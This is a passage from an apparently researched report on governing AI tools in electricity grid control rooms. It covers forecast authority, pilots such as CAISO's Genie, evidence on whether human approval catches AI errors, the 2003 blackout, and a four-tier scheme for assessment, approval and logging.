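None of these measures covers several fleets acting together. The UK government gives the example of hundreds of AI agents responding to the same signal and distorting a local price, even though no single decision caused the distortion. Four fleets that each obey a limit of 25 MW a minute can still move 100 MW a minute together. The government also warns that a large firm with advanced AI could influence a local network in ways the network company can't fully observe. Somebody has to see the fleets' combined output, and this should probably be the network company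 or the system operator, with a legal right to the data.

### Forecasts that steer decisions

A demand-forecasting system has the lowest of the five levels of authority because it only provides information. In practice, it can have more influence than an advisory system whose proposals engineers examine one by one.

Suppose that at noon an AI forecaster predicts an evening peak of 38,000 MW. Staff arrange for 39,500 MW of supply, which includes 1,500 MW of reserve, and keep a gas plant offline that needs six hours' notice to start. Demand that evening reaches 39,200 MW, which leaves only 300 MW of reserve, and it is too late to start the gas plant. The forecast led staff to rule out the plant before anyone in the control room that evening knew they would need it, even though the AI issued no commands.

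Many reserve rules are close to a formula. If staff always buy the forecast plus 1,500 MW, the forecast determines the amount and staff only enter it. The benefit also depends on following the forecast. Britain's solar forecasts can save the £30 million a year that Xinhua reports only because the control room relies on them to hold less reserve.

A grid operator can tell how much authority a forecast has in practice by counting how often staff change it. If staff changed none of a year's 17,520 half-hourly forecasts, either every forecast was good enough or nobody was checking. The operator could find out which by reviewing the days with the largest errors, since staff should have had reason to doubt the forecast on some of them.

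The remedies are fairly cheap. The forecaster can give a range instead of one number, and a conventional method can run beside it. If the two differ by more than, say, 500 MW, staff investigate before deciding not to use any plant that needs long notice. The automatic rule that converts a forecast into megawatts of reserve should also be approved separately, because it may affect the outcome more than the choice of AI model.

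### Tools in and near control rooms

Most of the tools that laboratories and system operators describe are meant to inform or recommend. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that acts as a virtual assistant to system operators, and presents it as an innovative concept meant to start a discussion about future control rooms. A year later, *AVEVA PI System + AI* (Choi, 2025) still described it as a proof of concept, in which the model communicates with control-room applications and runs on a utility's own premises. Choi also advised software vendors to make AI applications modular, which would help keep a fallback available because a module is easier to remove than a function built into the control system.

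The design pairs the language model with a digital twin, a simulation of the real grid that can test the model's answers. This provides much the same protection as the N-1 check in the switching case. The design is sensible, but a proof of concept cannot show how often the model would propose something wrong or how often the simulation would fail to detect the error.

NLR asks in its slides whether a chatbot could understand power-system information, process large amounts of it quickly, and be trustworthy enough to help control-room staff. Speed is the easiest to demonstrate. Trustworthiness matters most in an emergency, when staff most need help and have the least time to check the chatbot's answers.

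Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* has a more modest aim, which is to save engineers the time they spend moving between separate specialised tools for reliability checks, scheduling and contingency planning. Its AI agents run such analyses for them. A wrong result could still mislead an engineer, but the calculations come from established kinds of tool, and a colleague can run them again.

In 2025, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the grid for about 80% of California and part of Nevada, agreed to pilot a tool closer to daily operations. The tool, Genie, is a generative AI product from the software company OATI. GovTech reports that it would work on the system CAISO uses to manage hundreds of planned outages. In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, an OATI representative said "we're not really doing predictions here".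 The aim was to reduce the work of processing outage requests. OATI held months of listening sessions with more than 200 CAISO staff before tailoring the models to CAISO's past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures.

Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* adds that OATI was testing each of Genie's specialised agents separately to avoid invented answers. Full rollout would depend on whether the tool meaningfully shortened reviews without making the grid less reliable. That is a good condition. However, testing the agents separately can miss an error that one agent makes and the next accepts. Errors in paperwork can also affect the grid. For example, if Genie left one line out of a summary of planned outages, an engineer might approve two outages that together break the N-1 rule.

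A tool's authority can also grow after deployment. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power* reports that, if the pilot succeeded, Genie could eventually trigger real-time decisions to reroute power. Accurate paperwork would be almost no evidence that Genie could reroute power safely. The operator would have to treat the change as a new system, with its own replays, shadow mode and pilot.

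Ahmadi says the Volta programme at Britain's NESO gives operators tools to compare several scenarios and their risks, which leaves the choice with the engineer. In the US, the energy department's Genesis Mission is funding similar AI tools to support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

### How far autonomy should go

At Ofgem's AI Reg Lab in July 2026, participants discussed how companies choose investments in critical infrastructure. They agreed that AI should support decisions, not make them, and that people should remain accountable. They thought nobody should rely on a recommendation for a major investment if it couldn't be explained or challenged. They wanted oversight to cover both the model's performance and how staff review and approve its recommendations. These are the participants' opinions, not Ofgem's policy.

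An investment decision can take months, which gives a company time to commission a second study or send an engineer to the site, so leaving the decision to people has few drawbacks. But supporting a decision is hard to separate from making it. If an AI system reduces 200 possible projects to a shortlist of five and the board picks one, the AI has already rejected 195. The record participants demanded of how staff used the AI's output would help only if it included the rejected projects.

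*The Grid We Need Now*, Yu's final review for the UK government, looks much further ahead. The government's brief, in *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), already mentioned "the prospect of autonomous grids". Yu makes recommendations in four areas: operating and planning the grid according to risk, making sure consumers benefit from flexible demand, setting clear governance for growing autonomy, and speeding up the use of proven AI. Yu expects "a decade of delivery", and Xinhua reports target dates of 2035 for risk-based operation and 2036 for risk-based planning. Xinhua also reports a proposal for a national centre to test AI tools and help introduce them across the network.

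In the interim plan, Yu described some functions operating automatically within set parameters and safety frameworks, and warned that autonomy without suitable assurance brings new risks. Yu also imagined training AI to be the "world's most experienced control room operator" on real operating data and simulations of extreme events such as the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

Risk-based operation could change the division of authority more than any single tool. The N-1 rule requires the same protection in calm weather as in a lightning storm. Suppose an operator pays £20,000 an hour to turn down wind farms so that the grid can survive losing a certain line, and that losing it without this protection would cause £20 million of damage. The precaution pays for itself, on average, only if the chance of failure is above 1 in 1,000 an hour. That chance might be 1 in 50,000 on a calm day, for an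 expected loss of £400 an hour, and 1 in 200 in a storm, for an expected loss of £100,000 an hour. A risk-based operator would therefore spend less on protection in calm weather and perhaps more in storms.

The saving is attractive, but the approach makes the AI harder to check. In the switching case, an engineer could see that 975 MW is below 1,000 MW, but no engineer can confirm in four minutes that a failure has a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening in the next hour. If the true figure were 1 in 500, the operator would be taking a hundred times the risk it intended, and months could pass before anyone found out.

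NESO's experience with an existing method gives a reason to be careful with risk-based approaches. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* presents an independent review of how NESO weighs the risk of frequency problems against the cost of preventing them. NESO wanted to lower the minimum inertia, the momentum of spinning machines that slows changes in frequency. The reviewers found the general approach sound, but said it lacked detailed validation and relied on a simplified model of frequency. If probabilities are hard to validate for one well-studied problem, they will be harder to validate for a whole grid that AI helps to run. A sensible compromise would let risk estimates adjust the operator's margins, but only within fixed limits that rule out the worst outcomes.

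The Reg Lab's participants and Yu disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they were considering different decisions. Requiring human approval for every battery command is impractical, and there is no need for an AI system to choose investments by itself. The hard cases are dispatch and switching, which take minutes. Supporters of more autonomy can argue that engineers already face more instructions than they can examine, and that hurried approval provides only the appearance of control. But rare failures are the hardest to predict, and staff who stop making these decisions will lose the ability to resume making them.

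The case for caution looks stronger for switching than for dispatch, since a bad switching decision can black out a region and the AI saves little time by acting alone. Small dispatch changes to many batteries and generators are a reasonable place to start giving AI authority, because an operator can cap the total megawatts and reverse most mistakes quickly. The UK government names staged deployment, shadow operation and a progressive transfer of responsibility as key considerations, but in September it was still asking the industry how to stage autonomy safely. McCluskey has said that Britain cannot introduce vulnerabilities from technology that nobody has fully explored.

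People can remain accountable for decisions they never see, but they need to be accountable for something specific. The government suggests asking "how was the system set up to make decisions like that?" For the battery controller, answering that question means naming the person who approved the limit of 0.5 kilowatts a minute, the person who checks the limit when the fleet doubles, and the person who last tested the stop command.

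## Whether human oversight catches AI errors

Naming the person who approves an AI system's actions settles who is accountable, but that person may still miss a mistake. Many risk schemes lower a system's risk rating on the assumption that whoever approves its output will catch its errors. Jones and colleagues, for example, gave AI that controls customers' devices a lower rating partly because people oversee it. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption when it recommends that AI agents working on grid studies pause for human approval at steps that involve critical judgements.

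An assessor who gives credit for approval relies on four premises:

1. The person notices that something is wrong.
2. The person knows enough to judge the matter better than the AI did.
3. The person has time to check.
4. The person is willing to overrule the AI.

The person stops an error only if all four premises hold for it. If each holds 90% of the time when the others do, the person stops about 66% of errors (0.9⁴). To stop 90%, each premise would have to hold about 97% of the time.

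### Tests with grid staff

Very few studies have tested AI advice on people who run power grids. The study closest to daily operations comes from TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. Its GridOptions tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to prevent overloaded lines. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. All eight completed 11 small tasks, and four operators did so without help. The average success score was 90 out of 100, and trust in AI tools averaged 69. Three operators also did freer tasks and rated their workload at zero.

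These scores show that operators can use the tool, but not that they can catch its mistakes. An operator succeeded at a task by choosing the right steps in the software. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the AI never gave a poor solution during the test, and suggest testing poor solutions and more stressful conditions next.

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, of an early neural-network adviser called ACAT. The only participant, an engineer who had worked for several utilities, fixed possible violations of the grid's limits in a simulated control room, alternately with and without ACAT, in trials of about ten minutes. The tool made no significant difference to speed or to the number of actions, partly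 because the engineer mostly ignored it. Its advice departed from normal operating practice, and it identified equipment by number instead of by the substation names that operators know. One person's results can't establish how often operators ignore such advice, but they show that reviewers can also trust an AI too little.

In a later set of PNNL experiments, operations engineering staff made adjustments to a standard test network. Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, scored the cost and risk of those adjustments. Staff with the AI did better than the AI alone in 83% of scenarios. They did at least as well as staff without the AI in 57% of scenarios, and worse in the other 43%. This is the most encouraging of the three studies, because people usually improved on the AI's answer. But the score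 measures the quality of the final action, and a risk assessor needs to know what share of wrong recommendations the staff caught. None of the three results provides that figure.

European projects may eventually provide evidence on whether human oversight catches AI errors. The French transmission operator RTE and the research institute SystemX have worked on an AI assistant for pilots and for grid, rail and telecoms staff. *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2026), written in 2024, describes workshops in which operators corrected and approved mock-ups. In the resulting design, the AI makes recommendations only when the operator asks for them. The next step was to test the final prototype with users.

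RTE and TenneT are also partners in AI4REALNET, a €4 million EU project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027. By September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and methods for measuring operators' trust and workload, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Of the 17 project publications CORDIS lists, only the GridOptions test appears to have tried a tool on grid operators. In the presentation *AINETUS*, project coordinator Bessa (2026) gave April 2026 as the planned date for integrating the software components at RTE.

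Aviation studies have recruited more professionals. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes how 21 commercial pilots tried out an AI assistant over one month in autumn 2025. Researchers who study industrial control rooms often rely on younger volunteers. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), for example, describes a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, whose average age was 25. A shift engineer with 20 years' experience might catch more errors than these participants, or might be more used to accepting what the screen shows.

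### Noticing the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Most of the classic evidence comes from aviation and process control. In a 1992 simulation of an engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

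In a later laboratory experiment on how this happens, an automated aid advised 24 people on faults in a simulated process plant, and the researchers recorded how much information each person looked up to verify the advice. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed false advice checked especially poorly.

Giving an AI less authority may not make people better at catching its errors. The first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* compared three aids that did different amounts of the work. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did. A grid operator whose AI only recommends switching actions, with no connection to the breakers, therefore still has to worry about engineers accepting bad recommendations.

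Errors are also much rarer in a control room than in most experiments. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a test of AI advice in medical emergencies where three of every 12 recommendations were deliberately wrong. An adviser that makes ten recommendations a day and errs once in 1,000 would produce one error every 100 days on average. After three months of good advice, careful checking starts to feel like wasted effort. Laboratory results therefore probably overstate the share of errors people would catch at work.

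### Knowing better than the AI

The largest body of evidence on whether people improve an AI's decisions comes from outside the energy sector. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed, which produced 370 comparisons across the experiments.

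People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The loss was 0.27 for decisions between fixed options, which is roughly what approving a switching proposal involves.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

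| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Errors after people joined the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct | Rose from 27% to 31% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct | Fell from 27% to 10% |

People removed nearly two-thirds of the AI's errors in the bird task but added errors in the hotel task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves over the AI.

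This is a problem for the switching adviser, because an operator would buy it to find options that engineers miss. If the adviser is better than engineers on average, it belongs with the cases in which human involvement reduced performance. An assessor who gives full credit for the engineer's approval would then count a source of errors as a safeguard.

One reason not to go that far is that the participants included doctors, students and online workers, and results varied enormously between experiments. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. Suppose an engineer rejects ten good AI recommendations, wasting £5,000 each time, and stops one that would have blacked out a city. The decisions are less accurate than the AI's alone, but preventing the blackout is worth far more than the £50,000 wasted. Grid engineers can also check recommendations in a way that participants in most experiments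 could not. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers already work out solutions by hand and verify them with simulations, so they could test an AI's proposal the same way.

Expert operators' knowledge may not last, though. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) point out that these experts have limited time to mentor newcomers, and propose that AI agents help to fill the gap. A newcomer who learns the job from an AI may also learn its mistakes, and would then be unlikely to catch them.

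### Having time and being willing to refuse

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports on two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. Time pressure rose and forecast uncertainty fell as the time to act approached, so operators have the most time to check advice when it is hardest to tell whether the advice is right. A day ahead, a strange recommendation might just reflect a different wind forecast, and by the time operators can see the problem clearly, ten minutes ahead, they have to hurry.

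*Australian Research in Power Systems Transition (AR-PST) Topic 3 Stage 5* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two people wore eye-tracking glasses during a training day at Australia's market and system operator. Each workstation has seven screens, and operators have to combine information from many separate applications. Investigating one alarm took 2.5 minutes, and a task that combined an alarm with a limit on the network took 6.5. The engineer in the earlier switching example had 12 minutes to decide, so the combined task would take more than half of that time, and a backlog like Waymo's would leave even less.

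There is less evidence about whether people are willing to overrule AI advice. The PNNL engineer disregarded ACAT freely, but refusing advice in a simulation costs no real money, and no manager questions the decision afterwards. None of the three studies with grid staff reports how people behave under financial or managerial pressure. Unnecessary refusals are also a problem, because a reviewer who rejects nearly everything will stop the bad advice but make the tool worthless.

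### The alarm failure of August 2003

Operators who rely on a tool can also fail to notice that it has stopped working. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed early in the afternoon without warning the operators. Three high-voltage lines then touched trees and went out of service. The operators normally learned of such losses from the alarms, so they didn't know about these and "took no action" that might have contained the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The blackout that followed cut power to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada.

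The software was not AI, but the same thing could happen with an AI tool. FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* quotes the official investigators' finding that operators "remained unaware that their electrical system condition was beginning to degrade". But they had other sources of information. Shepard's *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (2003) reports at least three conversations between FirstEnergy and the regional grid coordinator as the trouble grew.

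Accounts of the 2003 blackout emphasise different causes, but they are compatible. The Register (2004) reports that the investigators' final report listed the alarm software's silent failure among the direct causes. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations. The software did fail, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* found that FirstEnergy also had no procedure to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. Such a procedure might have reduced the fault to a nuisance.

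If an AI tool that recommends grid switching makes no proposals for an hour, it may have found nothing to improve, or it may have crashed. Human approval can't catch the crash, because there is nothing to approve. A demand forecaster with a frozen weather feed is harder to notice, because it keeps producing plausible numbers. A better safeguard is to give the tool a test case with a known answer every few minutes and have separate equipment sound an alarm if the answer is late or wrong. Staff should also be able to see when each of the tool's data feeds last changed.

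### Remedies and their evidence

Developers often respond to automation bias by showing how confident the AI is or explaining its reasoning. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations may still help an investigator after an accident, but an assessor shouldn't lower a system's risk rating because it provides them. TenneT's tool shows several options, with the evidence for and against each. That seems more useful, but the tool still needs to be tested with bad options included.

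Another remedy is to ask engineers for their own judgement before they see the AI's, because people who have already studied the problem should be less likely to adopt a wrong answer. In experiments, helping people form their own view of a high-stakes decision has reduced their over-reliance on an AI partner, which gives the broader idea some support. The remedy takes time, so an outage planner with a week to spare could use it for every case, while a control-room engineer might use it for one recommendation in ten on quiet shifts.

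Training people on the machine's failures has also had some success. In the process-plant experiment with 24 people, those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, though the training did not remove the risk entirely. A grid operator could also insert known errors into routine work, as airports insert false images of weapons to test the staff who screen luggage. This would keep engineers alert and measure how many errors they catch. A separate block must stop any planted error that an engineer approves from reaching the grid. The operator should not plant errors during a storm, when they would waste time that engineers need.

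PNNL is developing courses along these lines. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes 12 hours of training in critical thinking, including simulated emergencies. During these, researchers record which displays operators open and in what order. In a separate course on AI, trainees compare cases that a tool classified correctly with ones it got wrong. PNNL's earlier training involved four utilities, so these courses might eventually produce the missing evidence from real operators.

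The case for practising without the tool rests mostly on evidence about people who don't. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated aid. This shows that the problem is real, but not how well practice would prevent it. An operator that already schedules practice shifts could find out by comparing performance on them over a year.

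Another approach is for the AI to limit the actions a person can choose from instead of recommending one. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested this with volunteers playing a game in which they tried to stop a fire from spreading. As its title states, their decisions improved. If this were used for switching on the grid, engineers would still make the choice, but they might never learn that the AI had removed the best option.

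### Comparing approval with present practice

Operators also make mistakes without AI advice. FirstEnergy's operators had no AI, and *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen, 2018) examined biased decisions in simulated reactor emergencies that did not involve AI. It would be unreasonable to reject an AI adviser because engineers miss some of its errors if they would make more errors without it.

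Suppose engineers working alone make one unsafe switching decision in 1,000. An adviser makes an unsafe recommendation once in 500, and engineers catch 80% of those. Only one decision in 2,500 is then unsafe, which is a clear improvement. If they catch only 40%, the figure is about one in 830, and the grid is worse off than before. The break-even point is 50%. (This ignores any new mistakes that engineers make when they reject good advice.)

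So the reply is right about the comparison, but operators still need to know how many errors people catch. An operator can measure this by giving staff the same past events with and without the AI, and recording what the AI would have done alone. Researchers in air traffic control have begun to work on tests of this kind. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to evaluate AI agents using a regulated assessment framework. Many of the researchers are from the British air traffic company NATS.

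Even with equal error rates, the arrangement that uses copies of one adviser would be less safe, because the copies can all fail at once and each engineer would see only one of the bad recommendations.

### How much credit to give

Human approval can make harm less likely but not less severe. If an engineer approves a bad switching action, it blacks out the same region as it would have without review. Any credit an assessor gives for human approval should therefore lower only the likelihood rating, not the severity rating.

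A risk assessment should give human oversight no credit for catching errors unless someone has measured how many it catches. The pilots who used the automated checklist in 1992 were trained professionals with contrary evidence in front of them, yet they stopped only a quarter of the errors. An assessor who had assumed they would stop 90% would have underestimated the remaining risk more than sevenfold.

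Testing engineers with planted errors can justify some credit for human oversight. If they catch 45 out of 50, they have missed 10%, but with so few cases their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. The assessor should therefore divide the likelihood of harm by five, not ten. Dividing by ten would require about 30 planted errors with no misses, by the same rule of three that applies to pilots. Dividing by 100 would require about 300 with no misses, and staff would probably recognise the tests long before then.

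A factor of ten is therefore a sensible maximum for the risk reduction credited to human review. It would put a well-tested reviewer at the bottom of SIL 1, the weakest level for an automatic safety function. The errors planted to test the reviewer also have to resemble the dangerous ones. If conventional software already rejects proposals that break the N-1 rule, the test should use proposals that pass this check but are wrong for another reason, such as an outdated record of which breakers are open. Otherwise the assessor would count the same protection twice.

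For the four example systems, this leads to quite different amounts of credit:

| System | Who checks the output | Reasonable credit on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure assistant | A worker who asked because they were unsure | None for safety instructions, unless tests show that workers compare the answer with the approved procedure |
| Demand forecaster | Staff with hours to spare and a second forecast | Up to ten for ordinary errors, based on how often staff corrected bad forecasts |
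| Switching adviser | An engineer with minutes to decide | The tested figure in calm conditions, and none when proposals are queuing |
| Battery controller | Nobody, before it acts | None |

The credit should also expire. An operator that tested its engineers in the adviser's first month, when they were still suspicious of it, would need to test them again after a year of good advice.

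## How an organisation scales assessment, approval and records

An operator will retest its engineers after a year only if somebody has the job of arranging it. Other precautions can lapse in the same way, because people forget them once a system is routine. A company therefore needs a written scheme that sorts its AI systems into tiers and sets, for each tier, how much evidence to collect, who can approve a system, and when they have to review it.

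### What the guidance leaves open

Ofgem asks energy companies for clear accountability, change control, internal audit, records and regular review. It doesn't divide AI systems into tiers or say how often reviews should happen. Ofgem argues that detailed rules would have to cover every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes so fast. That is a fair reason for a regulator not to define tiers, but it means each company has to define its own.

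Ofgem is also vague about who should question a proposal. It wants "robust independent challenge" but accepts that this could come through "effective management", even though a manager who wants the project to go ahead is not independent enough to provide it. It is more specific about what decision makers should know, including whether the risk is rising or falling, how well the AI performs, what staff have learned from using it and what any audits found. Ofgem is firmest on responsibility. If an AI system causes a company to breach its licence, the AI's involvement is no excuse, and Ofgem can fine the company up to 10% of its turnover.

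The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries concentrate on the technical hazards in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They advise companies to understand AI's risks, decide whether operational technology needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies warn of models that become less accurate as conditions change, false alarms that distract operators, and staff who lose the skill to work manually. They note that predictive models typically run on the operational side of a company and language models on the business side. A company shouldn't rank risks by that division, because a procedure assistant on an office server can still cause a line worker's death.

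The agencies also want protocols that stop an AI model from taking potentially dangerous actions without human oversight, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. People cannot approve each action the battery controller takes, so they can oversee it only through limits, alarms and a stop command.

NIST, the US standards agency, began work in April 2026 on a version of its general AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) describe a guide that would help operators choose risk management practices and state their requirements to suppliers. They promise measurable steps for organisations at any level of expertise, but their two-page note is only a plan, so it contains no tiers or thresholds. According to NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, the agency will gather comments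 through a mailing list and an online discussion group open to every infrastructure sector.

Jones and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory come closest to a working scheme with a workbook of five steps in two phases. In the first phase, which can be done in one session, staff from operations, IT, cybersecurity, legal and customer teams describe a problem, match it to a use of AI with a known consequence level, and answer questions about risk. In the second, they examine the available data, money and skills, plan the project and choose safeguards.

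A utility may stop after the first phase, which is fine if it has decided against the project. If it goes ahead, it will have a consequence rating but no safeguards, because those come in the last step. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise periodically, for example once a year or when considering a new use of AI. Neither example would cover a battery scheme that doubled in size within four months.

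### Four tiers

This illustrative scheme is for a large grid company. Its 300 MW and 15-minute thresholds come from different parts of CIP-002, the North American standard.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible result | Wasted time, or losses under £100,000 a year | Larger losses, reserve wrong by up to 300 MW, or a power cut below 10 MW | A death, a power cut of 10 MW or more, or reserve wrong by over 300 MW | 300 MW or more lost or moved within 15 minutes |
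| Risk assessment | One page | A list of possible failures and what would stop each one | A detailed study, including shared causes of failure | The same, plus a grid study in which every copy fails at once |
| Who approves | The system's owner | Head of department | Operations director | The board, on the director's advice |
| Who challenges | An auditor, for one system in ten | An engineer from another team | A reviewer who doesn't report to the operations director | That reviewer and an outside specialist |
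| Tests before use | 50 typical tasks | A year of past data | Replays, simulations, shadow mode and planted errors | The same, plus stopping and restoring the whole system |
| What to log | Version and reported errors | Inputs, outputs and version | The same, plus safety checks and staff decisions | The same, plus readings from independent meters |
| Review | Every two years | Every year | Every six months | Every three months |
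| Reassess after | A new use | Also a new model or data source | Also growth of a quarter, a near miss or a changed safeguard | Also each extra 100 MW |

A system belongs in the highest tier that any of its possible results reaches. Assessors consider the worst the system could do within limits that other equipment enforces and staff have tested. An engineer's approval doesn't lower the tier, because it makes the harm less likely but no smaller. If one fault could affect several sites, assessors add up the megawatts at those sites.

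Even the one-page assessment should explain why the company needs AI for the job. Ofgem expects a comparison with conventional technology, and Jones and colleagues blame most failed AI projects on a poor match between what the business needs and what the organisation can do. If a spreadsheet would work as well, the company can use that and avoid the risks of AI.

Suppose a company has 200 AI tools: 150 in Tier 1, 40 in Tier 2, eight in Tier 3 and two in Tier 4. If each tool takes 2, 40, 400 or 2,000 hours of work a year, depending on its tier, the total is 9,100 hours, or about six full-time staff. The ten tools in the top two tiers take up 79% of that time. Treating all 200 as Tier 3 would take 80,000 hours, or 50 staff, and the two most dangerous tools would get a fifth of the hours they get under the tiered system.

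### The four systems as pilots and at full scale

The procedure assistant appears twice because its answers to general questions carry much less risk than its safety instructions.

| System | Pilot | Tier | Full scale | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure assistant, general questions | One depot | 1 | Several hundred substations | 1 |
| Procedure assistant, safety instructions | One depot, with the approved procedure beside each answer | 3 | Several hundred substations | 3 |
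| Demand forecaster | Can change reserve by up to 200 MW | 2 | Whole country, with no fixed limit | 3 |
| Switching adviser | One region in calm weather, with a separate N-1 check | 3 | 20 regions in all weather, with the same check | 4 |
| Battery controller | 200 homes, with a limiter | 2 | 50,000 homes, with a limiter | 4 |

Wider use doesn't change the assistant's tier, because one wrong safety instruction could kill a worker even if only one depot used the assistant. Using it at more depots makes such an accident more likely, so in Tier 3 a 25% increase in use triggers a reassessment.

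The battery controller moves up two tiers as the fleet grows from 200 to 50,000 homes. The limiter lets each battery change its output by 0.5 kilowatts a minute, or 7.5 kilowatts in 15 minutes. A bad command could therefore change total output by 1.5 MW across 200 homes and 375 MW across 50,000. The system enters Tier 3 at about 1,300 homes and Tier 4 at 40,000. If the company halved the permitted rate of change, the full fleet's output could change by only 188 MW in 15 minutes, and the system would stay in Tier 3. The tiers give the company a useful incentive to set a slower limit, which makes the fleet less dangerous.

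The switching adviser is the hardest to assign to a tier. During the pilot, the N-1 check offers good protection because calm weather makes several failures at once unlikely. At full scale, the adviser is also used in storms, when lines fail together and the check is no longer enough. However, an outdated record of open breakers could make the check wrong even on a calm day. An assessor who considers this credible should put the pilot in Tier 4, the same tier as full-scale use.

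To expand after a pilot, a system has to pass its gate and meet the requirements of its new tier.

### Approval and independent challenge

An approval should name the software version, the places where the system may run, its limits and an expiry date. Then, if someone connects the battery controller to another 5,000 homes without asking, everybody can tell that the approval doesn't cover those homes.

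The approver needs the power to refuse and a reason to use it. An operations director whose bonus depends on lower balancing costs has a reason to approve the switching adviser, so the reviewer should report to someone else. The reviewer also needs access to the test data, enough time to rerun some of the tests, and the right to send written objections straight to the approver. If the project team can edit the objections first, the board may read of "some remaining concerns about data quality" when the reviewer wrote that the breaker record was wrong on nine days out of 90.

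Ofgem suggests that companies consider appointing an AI officer, who might make sure that AI "not only drives value" but does so responsibly. The officer could coordinate the scheme but shouldn't also be the independent reviewer, because someone whose job includes getting value from AI will find it harder to recommend giving up a £20 million saving.

Few board members can check a power-flow calculation. Ofgem suggests training them or bringing in specialists, but a board can do much of its job with ordinary questions. It can ask what the worst result would be, which safeguard would prevent it, who last tested that safeguard, and what the reviewer disagreed with. If nobody can say who last tested the safeguard, the board should postpone its decision.

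A company can also lose control of a system when no new version or expansion prompts a reassessment. Ofgem lists several slow changes, including ageing, changes in the timing of the signals the AI reads, and shifts in how much staff trust it. Regular reviews are the main way to catch these. In a Tier 3 or 4 review, the reviewer should compare recent errors with those in the original tests, repeat the planted-error test, and watch staff use the system for a shift.

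### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

The expert's claim to Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's actions is one person's judgement, but *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) gives a reason to take it seriously. An AI system's behaviour depends on its model, data, configuration and policies, and the model itself may not give the same result twice. CISA points out that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so an investigator who repeats a question a month later may get a different answer even if nobody has changed the system.

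A utility therefore has to record what happens at the time rather than rely on reproducing it later. For the switching adviser, the control room's record of each decision should include the model's settings and the exact line flows and breaker positions the adviser read.

Storage is cheap enough to keep these records. If each of 400 daily recommendations needs five megabytes, a year's log takes up 730 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary drive. The battery controller's 45 million settings an hour, at 20 bytes each, come to about eight terabytes a year. For the battery controller, privacy is a bigger problem than storage. Ofgem warns that detailed household energy data can show when people are at home. The company might keep each home's record for a few months and the fleet's totals for several years.

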